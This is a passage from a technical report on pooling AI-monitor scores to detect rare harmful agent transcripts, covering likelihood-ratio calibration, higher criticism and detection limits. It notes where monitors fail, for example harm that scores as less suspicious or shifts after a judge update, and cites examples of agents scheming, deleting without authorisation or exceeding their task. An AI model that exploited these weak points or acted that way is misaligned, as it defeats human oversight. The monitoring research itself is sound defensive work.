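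The unbinned fit also relied on accurate ratios. When Benato and colleagues left out a step that corrected the classifier's probabilities, the estimated signal strength was wrong by 0.3 to 0.4, about twice the stated uncertainty. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' 2020 study, a formula that gave the exact ratio in a simplified problem did considerably worse than a neural network in a more realistic simulation. In the most realistic simulation, the formula did no better than an ordinary binned analysis.

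### Simulated and real backgrounds

Simulations make weighing look easier than it is, because physicists can generate as much background as they like from the same program that produces the test data. Benato and colleagues included six uncertainties about the background and the detector, and their stated ranges contained the true value about as often as they should have in 50,000 simulated experiments. But they note that real analyses can have hundreds of uncertainties, and their data left out particles that the detector misidentifies. Alvestad and colleagues did not simulate a detector. They argue that this matters less for comparing methods than for predicting actual significance, since the errors should largely cancel out. That is plausible for errors that affect both methods equally, but only a fit depends on the shape of the whole background distribution, so errors in that shape may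 not cancel.

IceCube offers a more realistic test because its astronomers can use real data for the background. *Time-Integrated Searches for Point-like Sources of Neutrinos with the 40-String IceCube Detector* (2010) explains that any single source would contribute only a small share of the events in its band of the sky, so the events in that band approximate the background.

*Search for muon neutrinos from Gamma-Ray Bursts with the IceCube neutrino telescope* (2009) compared the two methods using background from times when there were no bursts, though the signal was still simulated. The count needed a signal about 1.8 times as strong as the unbinned fit did to have a 50% chance of a five-standard-deviation detection. Part of the fit's advantage came from extra information about each neutrino's energy and from giving more weight to the bursts likely to produce more neutrinos. An earlier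 comparison in *The IceCube Collaboration* (2007), a collection of conference papers, found that the fit improved sensitivity by 30% over counting the events within a circle on the sky. It also found that the fit overestimated the signal by about 10%, because the astronomers had approximated how signal events spread around their source.

### How fine the grades need to be

Many monitors give a few grades instead of a precise decimal, but grouping need not make the test less powerful. Chen, Glioti and colleagues (2023) prove in *Boosting likelihood learning with event reweighting* that if the analyst sorts examples into bins by their likelihood ratio, L, and makes the bins narrow enough, the test on the bin counts is as powerful as the test on the individual examples. All the examples in a narrow bin have almost the same L, so the analyst can use the bin's ratio in place of each example's.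 This doesn't generally work for bins based on some other quantity, however narrow they are.

Baumgart and colleagues checked a case of this in their forecasts by comparing a fit with 46 energy bins to an unbinned fit. They did this for two kinds of dark matter particle, one of them at two possible masses, using 500 simulated data sets with about 320,000 background events each. The limits, expressed as the size of a region at the centre of the galaxy, were 5.1, 2.0 and 0.5 kiloparsecs with bins, and 5.2, 2.1 and 0.5 without.

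Bins also make it easier to set the cutoff. The number of clean transcripts in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, so we can quickly simulate many thousands of clean batches and measure how high the mixture statistic gets by chance.

Coarse grades lose information when they combine transcripts with very different likelihood ratios. Suppose a better monitor could split the Cs in the running example into a C+ grade, with 200 benign and 40 harmful transcripts, and a C− grade, with the other 700 benign and 20 harmful ones. C+ would have an L of 1,000 and C− an L of about 143. The combined signal would rise from 4.5 to 5.0 standard deviations, while the signal from counting Ds would stay at 4.0.

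## Turning a monitor's score into a likelihood ratio

The running example lists the share of benign transcripts and the share of harmful transcripts that receive each grade, so computing L takes one division. A real monitor outputs only a score, so the team has to estimate L from examples it has labelled.

### What calibration means

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if 70% of the transcripts it rates at 0.7 are harmful, 20% of those it rates at 0.2 are, and so on. Researchers often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual shares of harmful transcripts.

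A threshold count doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a monitor that rates from 0 to 1 the probability that an AI agent's transcript deserves a flag. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities. Squaring every score would change the threshold but not which transcripts cross it.

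The mixture statistic needs an accurate L for every score, which is a much harder requirement to meet. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which screen conversations for unsafe content, and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying but gave less reliable probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found calibration errors ranging from 0.127 to 0.368. The model with the lowest error also missed the most harmful items. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, had an error of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on the benign items it wrongly flagged. The 0.730 error is more worrying for pooling because nearly everything in a batch is benign.

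### From a probability to a likelihood ratio

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, seeing a score multiplies the odds of harm by L. If a share q of the calibration data is harmful, the odds before seeing the score are q/(1 − q), and a calibrated monitor's p gives the odds afterwards:

p/(1 − p) = L × q/(1 − q)

Dividing gives the conversion:

L = (p/(1 − p)) / (q/(1 − q))

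In *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and du Preez (2013) write this as a subtraction of logarithms. They point out that L, unlike p, doesn't depend on how common the target is, so a team can calibrate on one mix of data and use the result on another.

Suppose a monitor trained and calibrated on data that was half harmful gives a transcript a score of 0.99. That score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and dividing by the training odds of 1 to 1 gives an L of 99. In a batch with a base rate of 0.02%, the prior odds are 1 to 4,999. Multiplying them by 99 gives odds of about 0.02, or a 1.9% chance that the transcript is harmful. If only 1% of the training data had been harmful, the same score would give an L of about 9,800 and a 66% chance of harm. An analyst therefore can't use a reported probability for pooling without knowing what mix of data it came from.

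Balanced training data also squeezes the most important scores together. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated monitor would report these probabilities on half harmful data:

| Grade | Calibrated probability | L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.168 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.968 | 30 |
| C | 0.997 | 333 |
| D | 0.9995 | 2,000 |

The probabilities for B and D differ by about three percentage points, but their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 67. The probabilities for C and D would both round to 1.00 at two decimals. Reporting 0.999 instead of 0.9995 for a D would halve its L but barely change the calibration error.

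### Fitting a curve

Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

As *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) explains, the analyst fits A and B on held-out examples. Under this formula, log L is linear in the score, so each extra point multiplies L by the same factor. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the formula follows from assuming that benign and harmful scores each follow a bell curve, with the same variance. It also describes beta calibration, which allows a wider range of calibration curves.

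Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can work with little data. In the tail, though, it extends the fitted line past the last examples. If every harmful calibration example outscores every benign one, the best-fitting slope is infinite, as Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*. To fix this, they add a few artificial examples labelled both harmful and benign, which makes the line less steep and pulls every L towards 1.

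More data doesn't make Platt scaling accurate if the log of L doesn't rise in a straight line with the score. Suppose we number the grades in the running example from 1 to 4 and fit Platt scaling to unlimited data, half of it harmful. The fitted L is about right for an A (0.2) and a B (25), but too high for a C (3,100) and a D (380,000). The fit depends mostly on the As and Bs, where the uncertain cases are, so it extends the steep rise between them to C and D.

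### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never makes harm less likely. The analyst sorts the calibration examples by score and gives each harmful one a probability of 1 and each benign one a probability of 0. Each example starts as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower probability than the group scored just below it, the analyst merges the two and sets the merged group's probability to the share of its examples that are harmful. The analyst repeats this until the probability never falls as the score rises. Brümmer and du Preez prove that no other non-decreasing conversion of the scores fits the calibration examples better, at any base rate and by any of a large family of measures of fit.

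The best fit to the calibration examples can still be unreliable on new ones. If the top-scoring examples are all harmful, their probability of harm stays at 1 and L is infinite. If a team calibrates the running example's monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign transcripts, there is a 90% chance that no benign transcript gets a D. The method would then treat a single D as proof of harm, even though a clean batch contains about 100 Ds. Brümmer and du Preez themselves convert scores with smooth formulas and use isotonic regression to check how well those formulas work.

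Evidence is mixed on whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression works better with little data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases and found that Platt scaling did better below about 2,000, because isotonic regression overfitted. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic regression did better when estimating how well image classifiers detect rare categories from only tens of labelled examples. Neither result settles which method is better for pooling, because both studies measured overall performance, while a pooled test depends on a handful of extreme scores.

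### Estimating the two distributions separately

The analyst can also estimate the harmful and benign distributions and divide the first by the second. A histogram does this bin by bin, but a bin with harmful examples and no benign ones again gives an infinite L, and an empty bin leaves L undefined. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) warns that some bins may well be empty when scores are unevenly spread.

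Kernel density estimation avoids empty bins by placing a small bump at every example's score and adding up the bumps. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) tested it on simulated data with known likelihood ratios and found that its estimates were closer to the true values than those from logistic regression, the method behind Platt scaling. But the analyst has to choose the width of the bumps, and L can fall as the score rises. Above the highest few benign scores, L depends mainly on the chosen width.

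Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, build on this approach for physicists, who can simulate collisions but can't calculate how probable a given collision is. They train a classifier to tell two sets of simulated events apart and treat its output as a plain score. They run it on simulated events from each set, estimate how the scores are distributed in each, and take the ratio of the two distributions. They prove that this gives the exact likelihood ratio of the full data if the score always rises (or always falls) with that ratio. A poor classifier makes the test less powerful, but the test remains valid as long as the two score distributions are right.

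For mixtures, they recommend training the classifier on pure signal against pure background, then accounting for the signal's share of the mixture afterwards. This makes sense for monitoring too, because a batch with 0.02% harm looks almost identical to a clean one.

Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on a mixture with a 5% signal. Over 1,000 artificial data sets, the estimated signal share was right on average and varied about as much as an estimate from the exact ratios. The method did worse in the tail, where its ratios were irregular in regions with little data and its largest ratio was too small. Harm is also usually much rarer than the 5% signal in this test.

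### Errors in the tail

Morrison and Poh explain that the largest ratios are the least certain because a very large L comes from a score in the tail of at least one distribution, where adding or removing a few examples changes the estimate a lot. For a monitor, this is usually the tail of the benign distribution, which needs a large sample to estimate.

Standard measures barely register these errors. Forensic scientists grade likelihood ratios with a cost that *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* defines, in this report's terms, as

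½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/L) over harmful examples + average of log₂(1 + L) over benign examples)

A lower cost is better, and a system that always reports an L of 1 has a cost of 1. The running example's monitor has a cost of 0.425 with the correct ratios and 0.427 with the ratios from Platt scaling, which make a D's L 190 times too large. This error barely changes the cost because benign Ds are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

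How much this error matters depends on how the analyst sets the cutoff. If the analyst sets it by simulating clean batches with the same wrong weights, the signal falls only from 4.5 standard deviations to 4.4. If the analyst instead treats the total as the batch's true log likelihood ratio and raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1,000, every clean batch triggers the alarm. The log likelihood ratio of a clean batch should average about −8, but the wrong ratios raise that average to about +757.

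A quick way to check the ratios is to average L over benign transcripts. The average must be 1, because each grade's benign share times its L is its harmful share, and the harmful shares add up to 100%. For the Platt ratios, the average is 41. Cranmer and colleagues suggest a more thorough check, which is to reweight one set of examples by the estimated ratios and train a second classifier to distinguish it from the other set. If the classifier can do so, the ratios are wrong.

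Some forensic scientists cap L. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's software module *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* limits ratios to bounds set from data. Morrison and Poh describe the rule, which sets the cap at the point beyond which one more misleading example would make the system less useful than always reporting 1. Capping prevents extreme values such as an infinite L, but it can also weaken the signal. In the running example, limiting a D to a third of its true L would lower the signal from 4.5 to 3.9, slightly worse than counting Ds.

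Published evaluations often report error rates only at thresholds well below the highest scores. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of certain kinds of misbehaviour with a false-positive rate of 5%. A flag at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 16 to 18. The monitors' highest scores may well have likelihood ratios in the thousands, but we can't tell from these error rates.

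### When real harm scores differently

The numerator of L, which comes from the harmful distribution, has a different problem. Real harmful examples are few, so teams often write their own examples, prompt a model to misbehave, or use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to cause harmful behaviour. Real harm may look different from these examples, especially if the people or models responsible are trying to hide it.

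Evidence is mixed on whether artificial examples are good enough. Storf (2026) reports that monitors selected only on synthetic data still detected scheming (an AI agent covertly pursuing its own goals) in more realistic settings, although further optimisation led to overfitting. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on up to 153,581 relatively easy-to-construct examples of misbehaviour. The model got better at detecting similar misbehaviour, but not reliably at detecting new and subtler kinds. A score distribution measured on one kind of harm may therefore be badly wrong for another.

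Suppose the analyst in the running example assumes the usual harmful distribution, but the 200 harmful transcripts in the batch get 10 Ds, 20 Cs, 50 Bs and 120 As. The signal falls from 4.5 standard deviations to about 1.2, and a test that allows a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 1,000 would almost always miss the harm.

Little of this loss comes from the wrong weights. The best possible weights for the new distribution would give a signal of only 1.3, and counting Ds would give 1.0. Most of the signal is gone because the monitor rates the harm as less suspicious, and only a better monitor or a bigger batch can fix that. Wrong weights lose more signal when they overcount the wrong grades, as in the earlier case where an analyst expected too many Bs.

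Wrong weights don't cause extra false alarms as long as the benign distribution is right, because a clean batch contains no harmful transcripts. The cutoff of 1,000 also remains safe, since the average L over benign transcripts is still 1. But as with a threshold, the analyst must choose the weights before seeing the batch.

### How well language models grade severity

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested 16 language model judges on 2,904 records of coding agents at work. The researchers had a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. Each judge then graded the severity from 1 to 10. For comparison, Apollo produced reference grades with a more elaborate set of models whose input identified the inserted failure.

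Claude Opus 4.8 was the best judge at ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades (1 would mean the same order). GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the reference grades, with an average error of 0.90 points. Combining those two judges reduced the error to 0.85, though Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to measure them. Asking one judge repeatedly helped less, because averaging its scores reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

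Judges sometimes gave the same action very different grades. When an agent ran a full production pipeline although its task was only to fix a bug and write tests, the reference grade was 8, and the judges Apollo quotes gave grades from 2 to 7. When an agent committed a website token that was public by design, the reference grade was 2, and the judges' grades ranged from 1 to 8.

These results are encouraging for deciding what to read first, but they don't provide likelihood ratios. Apollo controlled which failures to insert and how severe to make them, so the mix of grades doesn't reflect ordinary traffic. To find L for a grade of 9, a team would need to know how often harmless sessions get a 9. Only 45 sessions had a reference grade of 10, so the study provides little evidence about the top of the scale. And because language models produced the reference grades, a judge could score well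 by making the same mistakes they did.

A consistent bias in a judge's scores does not harm pooling, provided that the team measured both the benign and harmful distributions with that judge. If the judge always grades two points too high, both distributions shift up by two points and each transcript keeps the same L.

### Coarse grades and changing judges

With a scale from 1 to 10, the team can estimate L separately for each grade without assuming any curve. Transcripts with the same grade must get the same L, and *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) uses a version of isotonic regression that guarantees this. But many transcripts tie at the top grade, and the analyst can't tell which of them are most suspicious. Averaging several judges' grades gives fractional values and breaks some of the ties.

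However, adjacent grades may not mean different things. *Rating the Raters* (2026) analysed how language models use rating scales and found that some scales had steps out of order, even where the models agreed closely. Merging neighbouring grades would probably fix the milder cases, and it also gives a pooled test more examples to estimate each L from.

Changing a monitor's prompt can shift its grades with little effect on how it ranks sessions. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) removed parts of a long prompt and regraded 1,094 sessions with three models. Removing the rubric that explained each grade raised the average error by 0.084 points, about twice what chance could explain, but hardly changed the rank correlation. A team that checked only the ranking would miss the shift and keep using thresholds and likelihood ratios from the old prompt.

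A new model version can do the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked 2,377 student essays. All five version changes shifted the marks, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Agent transcripts are different from essays, but the problem doesn't seem specific to essays.

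Sunkavalli recommends staying on one model version where possible and regularly regrading a fixed set of examples. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Regrading can detect a shift in the average mark this way, but a much smaller change can make a pooled test fail. If a new version gave a D to 3 benign transcripts in 10,000 instead of 1, a clean batch of a million would contain about 300 Ds instead of about 100. A fixed set of 100 benign transcripts would probably contain no Ds under either version.

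## Scanning all thresholds when the form of harm is unknown

A team looking for a kind of harm it has never seen can't calculate likelihood ratios and has little basis for choosing a threshold. It could try every threshold and keep the most alarming result, but this causes extra false alarms unless the team raises the cutoff to allow for the search. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) shows how to scan thresholds with this correction, building on the idea in Tukey's story about a young scientist with 250 tests.

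### How higher criticism works

The analyst first converts each score to a p-value, which is the share of benign transcripts that score at least as high. In the running example, the p-value is 0.0001 for a D, 0.001 for a C, 0.011 for a B and 1 for an A. (In practice these come from an estimate of the benign distribution.)

The next step is to make a threshold count at every possible threshold and express each excess in standard deviations. With N and f again standing for the batch size and the false-positive rate,

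standardised excess = (number flagged − N × f) / √(N × f × (1 − f))

Tukey proposed calculating this only at the 5% level and treating a value of 2 or more as significant. The young scientist's 11 significant results would give −0.4. Donoho and Jin calculate it at every threshold and take the largest value, which they call the higher criticism statistic.

The running example has only three thresholds to scan. To limit false alarms to 1 clean batch in 1,000, the cutoff for the largest of the three excesses must be about 3.5. At that cutoff, 136 Ds trigger an alarm, compared with 133 if the team had decided in advance to count only Ds. The scan still catches the batch with 200 harmful transcripts about 73% of the time, the same rate as counting only Ds, because some batches with too few Ds have enough Cs and Ds together.

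A monitor with decimal scores has far more thresholds, but the cutoff doesn't have to rise in proportion. Neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same transcripts, so their excesses rise and fall together. Donoho and Jin show that the largest excess in a clean batch of N scores is typically near √(2 × ln(ln N)), which is 2.3 for a million scores and 2.5 for ten billion.

Higher criticism uses nothing except counts and the benign distribution. The analyst doesn't have to guess the base rate or how harmful transcripts score.

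### The trouble with the highest scores

A single transcript can inflate the formula's result. In about 1 clean batch in 100, the smallest p-value is below 1/(100 × N). At that threshold the analyst expects 0.01 transcripts and sees one, which gives a standardised excess of about 10. The chance that the top score alone produces an excess above some large number x is roughly 1/x². Limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 clean batches would therefore require a cutoff above 30, and the test would miss most real harm. Donoho and Jin avoid this by ignoring p-values below 1/N.

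The Berk-Jones test, a close relative of higher criticism, is another way to avoid the problem. For each threshold, the analyst calculates how likely benign traffic is to produce at least as many flags as were observed, then keeps the smallest of these probabilities. The smallest probability is about 1 in 11,000 for 140 Ds. For the single extreme transcript above, it is 1 in 100, which is unremarkable after a search over many thresholds. Donoho and Jin prove that, for bell-curve scores, Berk-Jones can detect the same signals as higher criticism in very large samples.

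Leaving out many more of the high thresholds would be a mistake. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, found that leaving out the high thresholds severely weakens the test when the signal is very rare, whereas leaving out the low ones reduces power only slightly, and only for more common signals.

### The detection boundary

How far apart do benign and harmful scores have to be for detection to be possible at all? Donoho and Jin, building on work by the statistician Yuri Ingster, answer this for benign scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and harmful scores that follow the same curve shifted upwards. They write the base rate and the shift as

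e = N^(−b) and shift = √(2 × r × ln N)

A larger b means rarer harm, and a larger r means a stronger signal. In a batch of a million transcripts, b = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 harmful ones, b = 3/4 to about 32, and b = 1 to one.

The boundary comes from the signal formula for counts. If the threshold is at √(2 × q × ln N), about N^(1 − q) benign scores and N^(1 − b − (√q − √r)²) harmful scores are above it, ignoring factors that change slowly with N. Dividing the harmful number by the square root of the benign number gives a signal of about

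N^((1 + q)/2 − b − (√q − √r)²)

If the exponent is positive for some threshold, the signal grows with the batch size. The exponent is largest when √q is twice √r, so the best threshold is at twice the shift. Harmful scores are most common at the shift itself, but benign scores become rare so quickly as the score rises that a higher threshold works better. Both kinds are rare there, but a larger share of them is harmful.

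At that threshold the exponent is r − (b − 1/2), so detection is possible when r is greater than b − 1/2. When r is above 1/4, however, twice the shift is beyond almost every benign score, and there is no reason to look that far out. The best threshold is then near the highest benign scores (q = 1), where the exponent is 1 − b − (1 − √r)². The full boundary is therefore:

| Rarity of harm | Detection is possible when |
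|---|---|
| b between 1/2 and 3/4 | r > b − 1/2 |
| b between 3/4 and 1 | r > (1 − √(1 − b))² |

Below the boundary, every test fails as N grows, even the likelihood ratio test with the correct base rate and harmful distribution. Above it, the error rates of both the likelihood ratio test and higher criticism fall towards zero. Higher criticism therefore has the same detection boundary as the best possible test, even though it doesn't use the base rate or the harmful distribution.

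A simpler test looks only at the highest score in the batch. It needs r to be above (1 − √(1 − b))² for every b, which is a stricter requirement when b is below 3/4. For a batch of a million, the two boundaries are:

| Harmful transcripts | b | Shift needed, higher criticism | Shift needed, highest score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With only ten harmful transcripts, nearly all the evidence is in the most extreme scores, so scanning lower thresholds doesn't help, but with 200, some of the evidence is in lower scores. Donoho and Jin show that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to pick out individual cases while limiting the share of false positives among them, has the same boundary as the highest score. So for shifts between 1.8 and 2.0, an analyst can in theory establish that a batch contains harm even when this procedure can't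 pick out any harmful transcripts.

### A million scores is not a large sample

These shifts are limits as the batch size goes to infinity, and they are far too optimistic for a batch of a million. With 200 harmful transcripts and a shift of 1.8, the signal is about 1.0 standard deviations for the likelihood ratio test and about 0.6 for a count above the best single threshold. No test would be reliable at that strength. If the shift were 3, about 32 harmful and 32 benign scores would be above 4. A count at that threshold would detect the harmful batch about 95% of the time and falsely flag at most 1 clean batch in 1,000.

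The gap is larger for the batch with ten harmful transcripts. At the theoretical shift of 3.1 and the same false-alarm limit, a test based on the highest score would detect the batch about 2% of the time, and it would need a shift of about 5 to detect it 80% of the time.

Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their cases, b is 1/2 and r is 0.05, so detection is possible in theory. At the best threshold, the expected excess is 1.6 standard deviations for a million scores and 2.3 for ten billion. The second figure is below the 2.5 that a clean batch of that size typically reaches by chance.

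We should therefore use the boundary to understand which part of the data contains the evidence, and use simulation to find out what we can detect in a particular batch. Simulating clean batches also gives a more accurate cutoff than the double-logarithm formula.

### When scores don't follow a bell curve

Real harmful scores are unlikely to be a shifted copy of the benign ones. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* derives the boundary for a much wider range of harmful distributions. This boundary depends on how large the likelihood ratio becomes at scores that benign transcripts rarely reach. The paper also proves that higher criticism reaches this boundary even when the harmful distribution is unknown, as long as the likelihood ratio changes smoothly enough.

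Some of the results are encouraging for monitoring. If harmful scores are shifted by different amounts, in fixed proportions, the boundary depends only on the largest shift. The blatant cases therefore determine whether harm is detectable, even if most cases are subtle, though in a finite batch the number of blatant cases also matters. Harmful scores can also be detectable without being higher on average. If their variance is more than twice that of benign scores, enough of them land in the tail to reveal harm with b above 1/2.

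Higher criticism does worse when many benign scores are higher than the typical harmful one. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, studied benign distributions with power-law tails, where the share of scores above x falls like 1/x^a, so extreme benign scores are fairly common. A shifted group of harmful scores forms a narrow cluster, and a count of everything above a threshold includes all the benign scores beyond that cluster. Arias-Castro and Ying prove that no threshold-based test, including higher criticism and Berk-Jones, reaches the best boundary in this case.

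Scanning *intervals* works better because an interval can count only the scores near the cluster. Ignoring constant factors, the shift has to exceed N^((2b − 1)/a) for thresholds but only N^((2b − 1)/(a + 1)) for intervals. If a is 1 and a million scores include 200 harmful ones, these minimum shifts are about 25 and 5.

Arias-Castro and Ying also simulated batches of 30,000 scores. The interval scans performed better than the threshold tests when the tails were heavy but worse when they were lighter, even in some cases where the theory predicts that intervals do better in larger samples. Scanning intervals also takes longer, because the number of possible intervals grows with the square of the number of scores.

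Intervals would add little in the running example, where each grade above B has only about a tenth as many benign transcripts as the grade below. Even if all the harmful Ds disappeared, counting Cs and Ds together would give a signal of 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the Cs alone. Intervals would help more if the monitor gave its highest scores to some common and harmless activity, such as authorised security testing, and slightly lower scores to the harmful activity.

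Treating scores separately can also waste evidence. Donoho and Kipnis (2021), in *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism*, consider signals that affect several related scores at once. If each harmful event shifts four scores by the same amount, combining the four into one score doubles the shift relative to the random variation. Higher criticism can then detect signals that it would miss if applied to the scores separately.

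### Finding a few edited sentences

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) used higher criticism to test whether a person had edited an article written by a language model. The few human sentences correspond to the rare harmful events. Kashtan and Kipnis scored each sentence by how improbable its words were under a second language model, since human sentences tend to be less predictable. They turned each score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of machine-written sentences of the same length, then combined the p-values with higher criticism.

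In tests with artificially mixed articles and a 5% false-alarm rate, the method had some power when an article had only 50 sentences and humans had written 10% of them. It was also more accurate than using the smallest p-value alone or training a classifier on numerical summaries of whole articles.

A harder test used 18 biographies written by GPT-3.5. A human editor had changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in each. Every edited biography had a higher value than its original, but the number that crossed the 5% significance level depended on the scoring model:

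| Scoring model | Edited biographies flagged | Unedited biographies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Three false alarms in 18 is more than the 5% rate should usually produce, although the sample is small. For most sentence lengths, Kashtan and Kipnis had only around a hundred machine-written sentences for comparison, so no p-value could be much smaller than 1 in 100. No article was therefore significant under the standard correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sentences. Higher criticism could still work because it detects when too many sentences have fairly small p-values.

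The method also produces a list of suspect items. Once the test raises an alarm, the analyst can read every item that scored above the threshold where the excess was largest. Many of these items may be harmless, like the Ds in the running example, but the list gives reviewers a place to start when they had no threshold in mind beforehand.

### Watermarks in edited text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output, using a secret key to help choose each token (a word or part of a word). Someone with the key can calculate a score for every token. The distribution of these scores is known exactly for text without the watermark, an advantage monitoring teams don't have. Editing destroys the pattern in some tokens and leaves it in others, so edited text is a mixture of the kind described earlier.

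In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared existing detectors, which add up a fixed function of each token's score, with their own method, which scans all thresholds and leaves out the most extreme p-values. One version of their method is equivalent to higher criticism. They prove that the scan reaches the same detection limit as the likelihood ratio test, while sums with a fixed function generally don't. For one strength of watermark in a text of 10,000 tokens, their formulas imply that about 6% of tokens must still carry the watermark for the scan to detect it, compared with about 40% for the sums.

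The mixture statistic is also a sum, but its weights depend on the base rate and the harmful distribution. A scan adapts to these by finding the threshold where the excess is largest, which a fixed function can't do.

The practical gains were smaller and depended on the setting. Li and colleagues tested unedited 400-token passages from OPT-1.3B at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the model almost always chose its most probable token, which leaves little room for a watermark, the sums missed about 60% of watermarked passages and the best scan missed about 30%. When the model chose more freely, the methods performed about equally well. In another test, they measured how much of a poem they could edit before each method could no longer detect the watermark. The scan tolerated edits to between 39% and 46% of the text, but the best of the sums was always within 1.5 percentage points of it.

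A test that reaches the theoretical limit can still do worse than other tests on short texts. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight tests that look for any departure from the unwatermarked distribution. For one watermark at a low-randomness setting, the test equivalent to higher criticism missed 51% of 200-token passages, while the best existing detector missed 39%. A chi-squared test, which sorts scores into bins and compares each bin's count with its expected value, missed 22%. With 400 tokens, the test equivalent to higher criticism missed 12%, the existing detector 27% and the chi-squared test 4%.

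Part of the advantage came from repetition. Models often repeat themselves at low-randomness settings, which repeats the same scores and distorts their distribution. Repetitive text without a watermark would also have distorted scores, so a test that looks for any departure from the expected distribution can raise an alarm for the wrong reason, and so can a scan over monitor scores.

He and colleagues left out one popular family of watermarks, in which each token's score is either yes or no. With only two possible scores, all of these tests reduce to counting the yeses. Similarly, if a monitor only reports whether it flagged a transcript, there is no range of thresholds to scan, and the team should use a threshold count.

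### Scanning compared with weighing

In very large samples, scanning counts across all thresholds can detect the same signals as the likelihood ratio test. The case for weighing scores therefore depends on how much power it adds in a batch of realistic size and how likely the weights are to be wrong.

Both matter in the running example. Suppose a team sets up its tests for the usual harmful distribution, but a batch contains a different kind of harm: 500 harmful transcripts, of which 400 get a B and 100 get an A. With false alarms limited to 1 clean batch in 1,000, the chances of an alarm are:

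| Test | 200 harmful transcripts with the expected scores | 500 harmful transcripts, mostly Bs |
|---|---|---|
| Count of Ds | 73% | 0.1% |
| Mixture statistic with the expected weights | 87% | Less than 1% |
| Scan of all three counts | 73% | 60% |

Weighing is clearly better when the team is right about how harmful transcripts score, but it is nearly useless against the unexpected kind of harm. The scan has somewhat less power in the first case but works in both. It also does slightly better than weighing when the weights are moderately wrong. In the earlier example where the analyst expected too many Bs, the mixture statistic would catch the 200 harmful transcripts about 68% of the time.

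A team can run both tests and allow each a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 2,000, which keeps the combined false alarm rate at or below 1 in 1,000. It would then catch the expected kind of harm at least 83% of the time and the unexpected kind just over half the time.

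## Estimating the benign distribution from a sample

So far, the analyst has known exactly how benign transcripts score. A real team has to estimate this from a calibration sample, which is a set of transcripts it has checked or believes to be benign. Suppose the sample comes from the same source as the monitored traffic, so the only error is that it may contain a few more or fewer high scores than usual by chance. For rare grades, this error can easily be larger than the effect of the harm.

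### The penalty for a small sample

In the running example, a calibration sample of 100,000 benign transcripts would contain about 10 Ds, typically varying by about 3.2 due to chance. To predict the number of Ds in a clean batch of a million, the analyst multiplies the calibration count by 10. This also multiplies the error by 10, so the prediction is typically off by about 32. The actual number of Ds in the batch varies by only about 10.

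The two errors are independent, so their variances (about 1,000 and 100) add, and the gap between the batch and the prediction has a standard deviation of √1,100, or about 33. The signal from the 40 Ds from harmful transcripts therefore drops from 4.0 standard deviations to about 1.2.

With m calibration examples and n monitored transcripts, the general formula is

signal = harmful transcripts flagged / √(benign transcripts flagged × (1 + n/m))

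Estimating the benign distribution therefore divides the signal by √(1 + n/m). Moving the threshold doesn't avoid this penalty, because it is the same at every threshold. Weighting grades or bins doesn't either, because the variance of every bin grows by the same factor. *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples* (Alexe, Bendavid and colleagues, 2024) derives this factor for binned fits in particle physics, where simulated collisions take the place of the calibration sample.

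| Calibration examples | Benign Ds among them | Penalty | Signal from counting Ds | Signal from weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
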